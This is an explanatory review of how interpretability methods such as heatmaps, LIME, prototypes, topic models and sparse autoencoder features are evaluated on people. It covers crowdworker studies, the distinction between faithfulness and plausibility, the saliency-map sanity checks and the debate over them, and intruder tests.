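# Testing interpretability methods on people: crowdworker experiments, what they found and what a rigorous evaluation requires

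## What it means to test an explanation on people

Interpretability research is a branch of machine learning that tries to make a model's behaviour understandable to people. Modern models, especially neural networks, learn from data by adjusting millions or billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why a model labelled a photograph "fox". An interpretability method produces an explanation of the model, such as a coloured map laid over the photograph, a list of weighted words, or a sentence or two of text. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human". By that definition, a claim that a method makes a model interpretable is partly a claim about people, and the way to check it is to test the explanation on them.

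Few researchers test their explanations on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, collected 18,254 papers on explainable AI and could confirm a study with human participants in 128 of them, or 0.7%. The true share is probably higher, because they searched only titles and abstracts. Abstracts often leave out the user study, as Müller (2024) notes in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, a review of 68 user studies of heatmaps. An earlier review of 300 conference papers, which Suh and colleagues cite, put the share at one in five.

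Researchers who do test explanations on people mostly recruit crowdworkers, who complete small paid tasks through online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific.

### One picture, four questions

Suppose a researcher shows a worker a photograph of a Labrador and an acoustic guitar, the label "electric guitar" that an image classification network gave it, and a heatmap that highlights the guitar's fretboard. The example comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), where the network gave "electric guitar" a probability of 0.32, "acoustic guitar" 0.24 and "Labrador" 0.21. To test the explanation, the researcher has to ask the worker a question.

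A researcher could ask a worker four different questions about this explanation. The first is whether she likes it. She may, since it picks out a sensible part of a guitar. Ribeiro and colleagues thought this explanation would raise trust in the classifier even though the label is wrong, because the mistake looks reasonable. The second question, asked with the label hidden, is what the model will say. The right answer is "electric guitar", and a worker who writes "acoustic guitar" has failed, even though the picture shows one. The third is whether the model is right. It isn't, but the sensible-looking heatmap may tempt her to say it is. The fourth is what is wrong with the model. She has to come up with something like "it goes by the fretboard and ignores the body", and one picture is weak evidence for that.

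Published studies mix these questions. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 people answered the survey question "Which heatmap provides the clearest and most accurate explanation?" Their answers measure preference, despite the word "accurate", because they could compare the heatmap with the object in the photograph but not with the model. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 participants first judged from the heatmap which class the model was focusing on, which they could get wrong. They then learned the answer and rated how well the heatmap had worked, which was a matter of opinion.

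*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) shows how much the choice of task matters. It gave Mechanical Turk workers two tasks using the same kind of heatmap on photographs of birds. In one, workers saw a single prediction with its heatmap and said whether they believed it. They believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. In the other, they saw four candidate predictions, each with its heatmap, and had to pick the correct one. They picked correctly 71.2% of the time when the model had classified the photograph correctly and 26.4% of the time when it had not, where guessing would give 25%. The first result looks like indiscriminate trust, but the second shows that the heatmaps carried usable information, though only when the model was right.

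Müller found the same dependence on the task across the literature. Heatmaps helped most consistently when participants had to detect a bug or a bias in the model. She found no convincing evidence that they help people sort pictures of everyday objects.

### The kinds of explanation

A heatmap of this sort is a *feature attribution*: it scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced with the guitar, shows how one can compute such scores without looking inside the model:

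1. Cut the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability it gives to the label in question.
4. Fit a simple weighted sum to those probabilities, with one weight per patch, and keep only a handful of patches (ten, for the guitar).

LIME fits the simple model g that minimises Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))². Here f(z) is the classifier's probability for the altered copy z, z′ records which patches are still visible, and π(z) gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. The result holds only for images close to that one photograph. It can also describe only the effects of showing or hiding patches, so if a classifier calls sepia-toned pictures "retro", no set of patches will show why.

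The same procedure works on text, with words in place of patches. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that distinguished Christian from atheist newsgroup posts with 94% accuracy. The words that influenced its predictions included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with Christianity or atheism.

A *prototype* explanation shows how an input resembles examples from the training data. ProtoPNet, one of the models that Kim and colleagues tested, classifies a bird by comparing regions of the photograph with small patches saved from its training photographs, ten for each of 200 species. It adds up the weighted similarity scores for each species and predicts the one with the highest total. The explanation consists of the matched pairs, such as a wing in the new photograph and a similar wing from a training photograph.

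Attributions and prototypes explain a single output, while other explanations describe a component inside the model. In *feature visualisation*, a researcher picks one unit of a vision network, starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step until the unit responds strongly. The resulting image, which often looks strange, is supposed to show what the unit detects. In language models a single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a few active features drawn from a large set. A person then reads the passages that activate one feature most strongly and tries to say what they have in common. The natural test of these explanations is whether a person can spot the pattern and recognise new cases of it, since asking whether the model is right makes no sense for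 a single unit or feature.

Finally, a user can ask a language model why it gave an answer, and the model will write a *self-explanation*. According to *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021), abstract explanations, such as sentences, are typically easier to understand than highlighted words but may reflect the model's behaviour less closely.

### Three levels of evaluation

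Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that researchers were judging interpretability by "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed sorting evaluations by how close they come to real use.

*Application-grounded* evaluation tests an explanation with real users doing the real task. If an explanation is meant to help doctors diagnose patients, doctors use it to make diagnoses and the researcher counts their errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by other people help with the same task.

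*Human-grounded* evaluation tests explanations on people, using a task simple enough for lay participants. *Interpretability and Explainability* (Marcinkevičs and Vogt, 2020) gives one of the LIME experiments as an example. Ribeiro and colleagues trained two versions of the newsgroup classifier, one of them on data with many of the misleading words removed. The uncleaned version did better on the standard test data (94.0% against 88.6%) but worse on a fresh collection of religious and atheist websites (57.3% against 69.0%). Mechanical Turk workers saw explanations from both and were asked which would do better in the real world. They mostly chose correctly, whereas choosing by the standard test score would have given the wrong answer.

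*Functionally-grounded* evaluation uses a score that a computer can calculate, without involving people. Marcinkevičs and Vogt mention masking the pixels that an attribution ranks highest and measuring how far the classifier's accuracy falls. Other scores count the features in a model or measure the depth of a decision tree.

Automatic scores are easy to compute, but Doshi-Velez and Kim consider them most appropriate once someone has shown, for instance in a human-grounded experiment, that what they measure matters to people. They make allowances for immature methods and for cases where a human experiment would be unethical. Researchers who promote a sparser model, for example, are assuming that someone has already tested whether sparser models are easier to understand. The condition matters in practice, because Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between their workers' confidence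 in the predictions and three automatic scores of how well a heatmap covers the object in the picture. Simplified human tasks need checking too, since lay people doing an easy task stand in for other people doing a harder one. Doshi-Velez and Kim left open which simplifications preserve what matters.

For the human-grounded level, they suggested three tasks. In *binary forced choice*, people see two explanations and pick the better one. In *forward simulation*, they see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In *counterfactual simulation*, they see an input, its output and an explanation, and say what would have to change for the model to give a different output. Later researchers mostly use "counterfactual simulation" for a reversed version, in which the experimenter changes the input and the participant predicts the new output.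 Researchers can check answers to both simulation tasks against the model, but they have nothing to check a preference against.

### Why understanding has to show in behaviour

Asking people whether they understand an explanation is simpler than testing them, but their answers can change once they see how they did. Kim and colleagues asked workers three times to rate their understanding of the method, on a scale where 3 meant "fair" and 4 meant "good". The average rating was 3.7 after they read about the method, 3.8 after they did the task, and 3.5 after they saw their scores. Several said they had done worse than they expected, and none said they had done better.

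In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues treat interpretability as a latent property, much as psychologists treat intelligence. Experimenters can't change or measure it directly. They can change the number of inputs a model uses or whether its formula is visible, then measure whether people predict the model's output, follow its advice or catch its mistakes. Interpretability is what connects these changes to people's behavior, and experimenters infer it from how the behavior responds. These outcomes need not change together. In the group's experiments on apartment prices, the presentation that made a model easiest to predict did not make its errors easier to catch.

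The inference also fails if participants can reach the right answer without using the explanation. Someone who recognises the bird, for example, doesn't need the heatmap. Kim and colleagues therefore used species that most people can't tell apart and withheld the names of the predicted classes. This prevented participants from relying on prior knowledge, but it also meant that a control group without explanations would have had no basis for answering. The results could only be compared with random guessing, which is a weak baseline.

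### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can seem clear to people, and even help them do better work, while misdescribing the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes *plausibility*, how convincing an explanation is to people, from *faithfulness*, how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output.

An explanation can be plausible to people without being faithful to the model, and vice versa. The newsgroup explanation built on "Posting" and "Host" is hardly plausible as a reason to call someone an atheist, but it showed what the classifier was using, and its absurdity made it useful. A worker asked to pick the better explanation might well have marked it down. Conversely, if engineers train a text generator on explanations that people wrote and attach it to a classifier, its sentences will resemble human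 reasons, but nothing ties them to the classifier's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg think that being plausible but unfaithful may be the worst combination. In their example, a judge reads a convincing account of why a model expects a defendant to reoffend and takes it for the model's reasoning. Language models' self-explanations raise the same worry. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes their answers as often highly plausible but not necessarily faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because different tests rest on different assumptions and can disagree.

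Measuring users' performance instead of their opinions only partly solves the problem, because false explanations can also improve performance. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust predictions with the nicer-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight would misrepresent which words the model relied on.

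Forward simulation comes somewhat closer to testing faithfulness. A person who works from a faithful explanation should arrive at the model's own outputs, so a failure counts against the explanation, provided the person read it correctly. Success is weaker evidence, because an explanation can give away the output without describing how the model produced it. Faithfulness can be checked more directly without participants. Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers that could use at most ten features for any input, so they knew which features mattered, and LIME recovered more than 90% of them. This check works only for models simple enough to have a known answer, which excludes the models people most want explained. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, since every explanation simplifies, and they call for measuring degrees of faithfulness instead of labeling explanations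 faithful or unfaithful.

### Why the participants are crowdworkers

On a crowdwork platform, a researcher posts a task with a price, and workers in the permitted countries accept it and submit their answers through a web page. In at least 61.8% of the studies Müller reviewed, the participants were lay people, mostly from Mechanical Turk. Domain experts took part in 8.8% of the studies and AI experts in 5.9%.

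Cost is an obvious reason to test explanations on crowdworkers rather than experts. Kim and colleagues paid $12 an hour, and one of their heatmap studies cost $70 for 50 workers who spent about seven minutes each. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recruited 1,250 people for their first experiment at $2.50 each, a little over $3,000 in wages. Recruiting that many specialists, such as radiologists, would be difficult at any price.

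The number of participants matters because people differ so much at these tasks. In the bird experiment, the average score was 71.2%, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between workers. With 50 workers, the standard error of the average is about 5 points. With three participants who varied as much, it would be about 19 points, which is too large to tell most explanations apart. Suh and colleagues found a number of papers that relied on only two or three domain experts.

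Crowdworkers are cheap to hire, but their work needs checking. Researchers commonly admit only workers with a good record (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues required an approval rating above 97%) and include questions with an obvious answer to catch anyone clicking at random. How well these filters protect the data is disputed.

The larger limitation is that someone with no training has to be able to finish the task in a few minutes. ProtoTree, another of the bird models in *HIVE*, takes each photograph through up to ten decisions in a tree with 511 decision points. Pilot participants found this overwhelming, so Kim and colleagues filled in the model's earlier decisions and asked workers to make only the last two.

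## The critiques of judging explanations by how convincing they look

People can find an explanation convincing even when it has almost nothing to do with the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues showed this for heatmaps, also called saliency maps, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They scrambled what a network had learned and checked whether its heatmaps changed. The heatmaps from some popular methods barely changed. The experiment had no human participants, but the result bears on every study that asks people whether a heatmap looks right.

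### Scrambling the network

Most of the methods they tested start from the *gradient*, which measures how much a small change in each pixel would change the network's score for a class. Guided Backpropagation also computes this, but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the layers, which tends to give a more attractive picture. GradCAM works from the network's last convolutional layer, so it highlights regions instead of single pixels. Guided GradCAM multiplies the Guided Backpropagation and GradCAM maps together. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients as the image fades in from a baseline, usually a black image, and multiplies the total by the difference between the image and the baseline.

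The main test has four steps:

1. Compute the heatmap for a photograph with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and compute the heatmap again.
3. Do the same to the next layer down, and continue until no learned weights remain.
4. Compare each heatmap with the original, by eye and with several similarity scores.

A heatmap that depends on what the network learned should change a lot when random values replace the learned weights. One example used a photograph of a junco, a small bird, and the image classifier Inception v3. The gradient and GradCAM maps changed as the weights were replaced, but the Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM maps stayed the same on every network and dataset the group tried.

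With Integrated Gradients, the bird's outline was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, but the signs of the scores, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the class, were scrambled almost at once. A viewer who sees only the strength of each score, not its sign, would miss the change.

In a second test, the group shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. On new images, this network could only guess. Its Guided Backpropagation maps looked somewhat different from those of a network trained on the correct labels, but they still marked most of the handwritten digit as evidence for the prediction. Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could easily mistake the Integrated Gradients maps from such a network for legitimate ones. They compare this to medical scans, where an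 explanation that stays the same after someone assigns the diagnoses at random can't have explained how scans relate to diagnoses.

### Why the pictures look right anyway

An edge detector is a classical image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no model and no training data, but its output closely resembles some of the heatmaps. In a photograph labelled "bird", anything that traces the bird's outline will seem like a good explanation, because the viewer supplies the reasoning herself.

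The group worked out how edges get into a heatmap for a very small network. It slides one 3×3 filter w over an image x, sets negative results to zero, and adds up the rest:

l(x) = Σ max(0, (w ∗ x)ᵢⱼ)

The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine filter results around it are positive. In a uniform patch of sky, either all nine are positive or none are, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge, the pattern changes and so does the gradient. This happens even if the filter's weights are random. The group suggests, but does not prove, that something similar happens in deeper networks.

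Multiplying the gradient by the image has a similar effect. If most of the image is black, most of the product is zero whatever the gradient is, so the shape of the object remains.

A heatmap's good looks are therefore no evidence that it describes the model. If a trained network and a scrambled one produce the same heatmap, nobody can tell from it which network was used. A crowdworker who approves of the heatmap has judged how well it fits the photograph.

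### The replies

Two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, Sundararajan and Taly, objected before the full paper appeared. Their *A Note about* (2018) replied to the group's short workshop version, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), and argued that the similarity came from how the group had measured it. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical handwritten-digit image are black. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline must give those pixels a score of zero, whatever the network, so any two maps agree on most of the image. When Sundararajan and Taly counted only the other pixels, the rank correlation between the original and scrambled maps fell from nearly 1 to about 0.4, roughly what one gets by multiplying the same image by two sets of random numbers. When they kept the signs of the scores, the correlation fell to zero even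 with the black pixels included. They conceded, however, that people look at the pictures and not the numbers, and that too little research had been done on how viewers interpret the difference.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, confirmed that the multiplication matters. Without it, one measure of similarity between Integrated Gradients maps before and after scrambling dropped by almost half. The image results did not hold for text. In a language model that classified film reviews, the word scores changed as soon as the researchers randomised the weights, with or without the multiplication.

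Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, raise a more basic objection about the task. A handwritten-digit image contains only a digit, so a trained network ought to rely on the digit and a random one may respond to it too. The two networks' heatmaps can then agree even if the method is perfectly sensitive to the network. In causal terms, the task is a confounder because it determines both what the network learns and which images the experimenter uses for the test.

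Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which a trained network should rely on a particular part of the image more than an untrained one would. In one task, each image paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. With both Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient, the heatmaps of untrained networks covered both halves, while those of the trained network covered the espresso. The two researchers agree that an explanation must depend on the model, but they doubt that the test can separate good methods from bad ones. Their own evidence consists mainly of example maps judged by eye, although they designed the tasks so that they knew which part of each image the maps should highlight.

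The scrambling test's results also depend on the network's architecture. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, note that scrambling starts at the top and initially leaves the lower layers intact. If those layers do not respond to a patch of lake, the layers above them cannot respond to it either, so a faithful heatmap should leave the lake blank both before and after scrambling. Many networks also have connections that skip layers, and scrambling one layer of such a network may hardly alter its output. Pure noise does very well on the test because two noisy maps never resemble each other. When Binder and colleagues instead blurred the regions that each method ranked highest and measured the effect on the prediction, Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, the opposite of the scrambling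 test's result.

Given these replies, the scrambling test looks like a poor way to rank methods. But none of the critics defends judging a heatmap by its looks, and on ordinary photographs a viewer still can't tell a learned heatmap from an outline. Researchers also still read too much into passing the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its heatmaps change when the weights are random, and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The result shows only that the heatmaps depend on the weights, and noise would also have passed the test.

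### Vague goals and untestable claims

Researchers relied on how convincing explanations looked partly because they had not agreed on what an explanation is for. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that researchers called models interpretable without defining the word, which gave their claims "a quasi-scientific character". Their goals included trust, finding causes, coping with new situations, giving people useful information and checking for fairness. An explanation can serve one of these goals and fail another. A doctor may find it useful to see similar past cases beside a diagnosis, even though they reveal nothing about how the model works. "Trust" also has several meanings. One might trust a crime-forecasting model to be accurate without trusting it to correct for racial bias in its data. Until researchers name a goal, they have no result to test, and readers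 can judge an explanation only by how it looks.

Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) argue in *Explainable AI* that AI researchers design explanations for themselves. They borrow the argument from the software designer Alan Cooper, who wrote that programs are hard to use because programmers design them for themselves. They say AI researchers also ignore decades of research on how people explain things to each other. According to that research, people who ask "why?" usually have an alternative in mind. "Because he was hot" explains why Mr Jones opened the window rather than leaving it shut, but not why he didn't turn on the air conditioning. People also want one or two causes instead of all of them.

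Some of this research is also a warning for anyone who evaluates explanations by asking people what they think of them. Miller and colleagues report that people do not judge an explanation mainly by how likely it is to be true, and that they favor simple explanations too strongly over more probable ones. A method that catered to these preferences would get good ratings even though some of its explanations would be wrong.

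Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that the field relies too much on intuition, which has sometimes produced an illusion of progress. Their examples are heatmaps and studies of single neurons. Someone who says that a heatmap "shows what the network looks at" has not said what would prove the claim wrong. Leavitt and Morcos accept intuition as a starting point, provided researchers turn it into a hypothesis that could fail.

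Newer methods do better because they often predict what will happen if a researcher changes part of the model. But in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) think many claims made with these methods still fall short. They imagine a translation model whose training data contain only male doctors. One neuron is active whenever the model chooses a masculine word. It may detect doctors, which would suggest a biased model, or it may detect men, which would not. Both interpretations fit the training data perfectly, and only a sentence about a female doctor or a man who is not a doctor can distinguish them. Lee and colleagues want claims about a model's insides to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They mention a real case in which a sparse autoencoder feature for refusing requests, found in chat conversations, failed to carry over to ordinary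 web text.

A falsifiable claim can still be of little use. Räuker, Casper and their co-authors surveyed more than 300 works on the insides of neural networks, and they complain that researchers commonly show hand-picked examples and treat hypotheses as conclusions. Hand-picked examples show a method at its best, but anyone relying on it needs to know how it performs on average or at its worst. A numerical score does not automatically fix this, because a team that invents its own test can choose one that its method passes, and a score that the method was built to maximise proves little. The engineer's remedy is a shared test on a useful task, such as finding a fault planted in the model.

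### How many papers test their claims on people

The share of papers with a human test depends heavily on which papers the surveyors count. Suh and colleagues got their 0.7% from two keyword searches of Scopus, a database of research papers. The first gathered papers on explainable AI. The second kept only those whose title or abstract had a word like "human" or "user" directly before one like "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview". That left 253 papers, about half of which had tested a method on people. The second search did not look for the word "study", so it would have missed a paper whose abstract mentions only a "user study". This is another reason to think the true share is higher.

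Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) put the figure at 11% in *Position*, which calls for better foundations in explainability research. They had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers from three large machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. To check the model's answers, they answered 25 randomly chosen questions themselves and agreed with it 88% of the time. Because these checks were spread over 20 questions, probably only one or two concerned user studies. They also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where such studies are more common.

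The other counts are smaller. Miller and colleagues went through the reading list of a 2017 workshop. Suh and colleagues cite reviews by Wells and Bednarz and by Nauta and colleagues.

| Survey | Papers counted | Where they came from | Tested on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | 17 | Workshop reading list | 4 (24%) |
| Wells and Bednarz | 25 | Explainable reinforcement learning | 8 (32%) |
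| Nauta and colleagues | 300 | Leading AI conferences | 1 in 5 |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 | Keyword search of Scopus | 128 (0.7%) |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 | Three conferences, 2023–24 | 11% |

Suh and colleagues report the first count as zero, but the table in the original paper lists four of the 17 relevant papers as having human data. Three of the 17 were reviews or position papers with nothing to test. No more than about a third of the papers in any of these surveys included human testing, and the two highest figures are based on very few papers.

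Many of the existing tests are weak. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues found, 13 did not report how many people took part. Many asked participants only whether they found the output explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse alternative, such as one with grammatical errors. Such studies count as human evaluations, but they measure only whether the explanation looks convincing.

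### What people cannot judge

Suh and colleagues call human testing the gold standard for claims of explainability and compare it to drug trials. Jacovi and Goldberg, who separated plausibility from faithfulness, take nearly the opposite view and want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness. A person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's computation would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Since people can't tell, they compare the explanation with how they would have solved the problem themselves. The same objection applies to scoring a method by whether it highlights the words human annotators would have chosen.

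The scrambling experiment supports these critiques, since it exposed a fault that viewers could not have seen in a single heatmap. The critiques apply most to ratings and preferences, and less to studies that measure whether an explanation helps someone do a task, as long as the researchers don't present the result as proof of faithfulness. If researchers claim that a method both describes the model and helps people, they need to test each claim.

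Other researchers object to requiring that explanations be useful, since someone who studies a network to learn how it works may have no user in mind. The critics largely accept this. Moshkovitz and colleagues exempt research whose main goal is scientific understanding, Suh and colleagues see little need for user studies when experts can check a discovery directly, and Miller and colleagues do not want a human experiment in every paper. The exemption is harder to justify when researchers also promise that their work will make models safer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of work on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, that safety motivates many of these studies but that it remains unclear whether current methods can handle the failures that matter most.

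Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that explainability research lacks a clear measure of progress, which deep learning had in its rising accuracy. This is their answer to the defence that the field is young and that theory will follow practice, as it did in deep learning. They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. About three quarters said the methods had helped them at least moderately, but 44% did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 24% had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. Some of the reported help may be real, but the survey only recorded respondents' impressions.

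## Intruder tests, from topic models to language-model features

A researcher can give people a task that has a right answer instead of relying on impressions. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced two such tasks for topic models, and researchers now use a version of one on the insides of language models. A topic model is a statistical method for finding topics in a large collection of text. A topic is a group of words that tend to occur in the same documents, and the model describes each document as a mixture of topics, for example 70% film and 30% business.

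At the time, researchers judged topic models mainly by how well they predicted the words in unseen documents. Researchers also printed a few sensible-looking topics in their papers to show that the topics meant something. Chang and colleagues wanted to know whether people could make sense of the rest.

### Finding the odd word out

In the *word-intrusion* task, a worker sees six words in random order and picks the one that doesn't belong. Five are the most probable words in one topic. The sixth, the intruder, is improbable in that topic but probable in another, so workers can't spot it just because it is rare. Most people pick "apple" from "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", but they can only guess when shown "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire".

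*Model precision* is the share of workers who pick the true intruder:

MP = (workers who pick the intruder) / (all workers)

If seven of eight workers pick "apple", the precision is 0.875. A worker who guesses has a one-in-six chance of being right, so guessing gives an average precision of about 0.17. If all eight workers guessed, four or more would be right only about 3% of the time.

Precision can also fall below chance. One topic from newspaper articles included "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight workers picked "taxis" as the intruder, but it was one of the topic's own words.

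The *topic-intrusion* task tests how well the model matches topics to documents. A worker reads a document's title and first few sentences and sees four topics, each shown as eight words. Three are the topics with the largest shares of the document according to the model, and the worker has to find the fourth, which has a small share. The score is the *topic log odds*, averaged over workers:

TLO = average of [log θ(true intruder) − log θ(topic the worker picked)]

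Here θ is the share of the document that the model assigns to a topic. A worker who finds the intruder scores 0, the maximum. If the intruder's share is 0.1%, a worker who picks a topic with a share of 10% scores log(0.001/0.1), or about −4.6. Workers and models agreed well on the Wikipedia article about the Lindy Hop, a dance, and poorly on the article "Book", which covers history, science and commerce.

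Chang and colleagues fitted three kinds of topic model, with 50, 100 or 150 topics each, to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. They removed proper names because early participants needed too much general knowledge to do the task. Eight Mechanical Turk workers completed each batch of ten tasks, for 7 to 15 cents a batch.

The correlated topic model, which allows some topics to occur together more often than others, was usually the best at predicting new documents, but workers did worst on its topics. Across all the models, better prediction went with slightly lower precision. The test itself may explain part of the correlated model's poor result, since an intruder drawn from a closely related topic is harder to spot even if the topic makes sense. Still, researchers could no longer assume that a model with a better statistical fit would have topics that were easier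 to understand.

### The scores that replaced the workers

Running an experiment for every new model is slow and expensive, so researchers looked for a formula that would predict what people would say. As Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, recount, the field settled on *coherence scores*, which measure how often a topic's top words occur near each other in a large body of text. The most common one, normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), gives each pair of words the value

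log[P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))] / (−log P(a, b))

where P(a, b) is the probability that both words appear in the same short stretch of text, typically ten words. If each word appears in 1% of these stretches and both appear together in 0.5%, the pair scores 0.74. If they appear together only as often as chance predicts, it scores 0. The topic's score combines the values for all its pairs.

The formula had some support, since Lau and colleagues had shown in 2014 that such scores correlated with human ratings and with success at word intrusion. Their evidence came from the topic models of the time, but researchers later applied the scores to newer, neural topic models. Hoyle and colleagues examined 40 papers on neural topic models, all of which claimed more coherent topics than earlier methods. None had asked people to judge the topics, and only about a quarter stated which body of text they had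 used to calculate the scores.

Hoyle and colleagues then ran the missing experiment, comparing one older model with two neural ones on Wikipedia and *New York Times* articles. They recruited workers through Prolific and had at least 15 judge each topic, because they calculated that the eight in the 2009 study were too few to detect realistic differences between models. Some workers did word intrusion, and others rated on a three-point scale how related a topic's words were.

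D-VAE, one of the neural models, had clearly the highest NPMI score, and the older model came second. The human results were much closer. Workers found 70% to 80% of the intruders whichever model the topics came from. D-VAE did somewhat better on intrusion, while the older model got higher ratings.

The scores still correlated positively with human judgements, mostly between 0.2 and 0.5, but that is too weak to choose between models, which is what researchers were using them for. Hoyle and colleagues repeatedly drew two random sets of topics and treated them as the output of two different models. Depending on the score and the data, between 19% and 48% of the significant differences in coherence came with no meaningful difference in the human judgements.

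One reason for the mismatch is that coherence scores favour obscure topics. Rare technical words score highly because they occur almost exclusively together. Workers said they knew the words in only about 70% of cases for D-VAE, compared with over 90% for the other two models.

The human test can also underrate topics that take background knowledge to recognise. One *New York Times* topic contained "bedroom", "bath", "taxes", "market", "broker" and "weeks". Readers of the newspaper's property listings would recognise it, but only 23% of the workers found the intruder. Topic models are mostly for people who know their documents well, such as political scientists or historians, and they may see patterns that crowdworkers miss.

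In *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026) therefore used participants who knew the subject. They fitted six kinds of topic model to 16,917 articles from philosophy of science journals and gave the intrusion task to five philosophy undergraduates. The students saw four topic words and one intruder, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. They found 69% of the intruders for Top2Vec, the lowest share for any method, although it had the highest coherence scores. They found 90% for BERTopic, which had the second-lowest coherence. With only five annotators and wide margins of error, the exact ranking is uncertain, but workers' unfamiliarity with the words no longer seems to explain the mismatch between coherence scores and human results.

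Prouteau and colleagues also noticed that the students found the intruder less often when its meaning was close to that of the topic words. BERTopic's intruders were probably easier to find than those of some other methods. Adjusting for this lowered BERTopic's score by only 1.35 percentage points and left the ranking unchanged. The difference could be larger in another experiment, so they recommend matching the intruders for difficulty in advance.

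### Rating neurons and features

Researchers who study the insides of language models have a similar problem, because a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can produce more than a hundred thousand features, and not all of them have a pattern people can recognise. They too began with human judgement and then automated it.

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) is a careful example of the human version. It introduced a new SAE design, JumpReLU, and tested whether its features were harder to interpret than those of two existing designs. Five raters each judged one feature from each of 81 SAEs, 27 per design, in random order and without knowing the feature's design. They looked at passages that activated the feature strongly, weakly and in between, then answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" when asked whether it mostly stood for a single thing. The 405 answers had a similar distribution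 for all three designs.

Blinding the raters prevented them from favouring the new design. But with 135 answers per design, a real difference of ten percentage points could easily go unnoticed. The raters' answers also could not be marked wrong, so someone who imagined a pattern would just answer "yes", whereas in an intruder test she would usually pick the wrong item.

Five people can't rate a hundred thousand features, and in 2023 Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced an automated method for neurons, the individual units of a network. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used a version of it on SAE features:

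1. Show a language model some passages, with a number for how strongly each word activates the feature.
2. Ask it to write a short explanation of what the feature responds to.
3. Give a language model the explanation and the passages without the numbers, and ask it to predict the numbers.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real numbers.

In effect, a language model takes the place of a person in a simulation test. The score depends heavily on which passages the test includes. The passages that activate a feature most strongly, called *top-activating* passages, usually show its pattern most clearly. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), scores fell significantly when the test used only randomly chosen fragments, although SAE features still scored higher than the alternatives.

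### Intruders among passages

A poor score on the automated method can mean either that the feature has no pattern or that the language model described the pattern badly. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, avoid this problem by leaving out the description and returning to the intruder test. They show five short passages. Four activate the feature, and the fifth, the intruder, activates a different feature instead. They highlight the words that activate the feature in the four genuine passages and random words in the intruder. The four genuine passages activate the feature about equally strongly, so the test can cover weak activations as well as strong ones.

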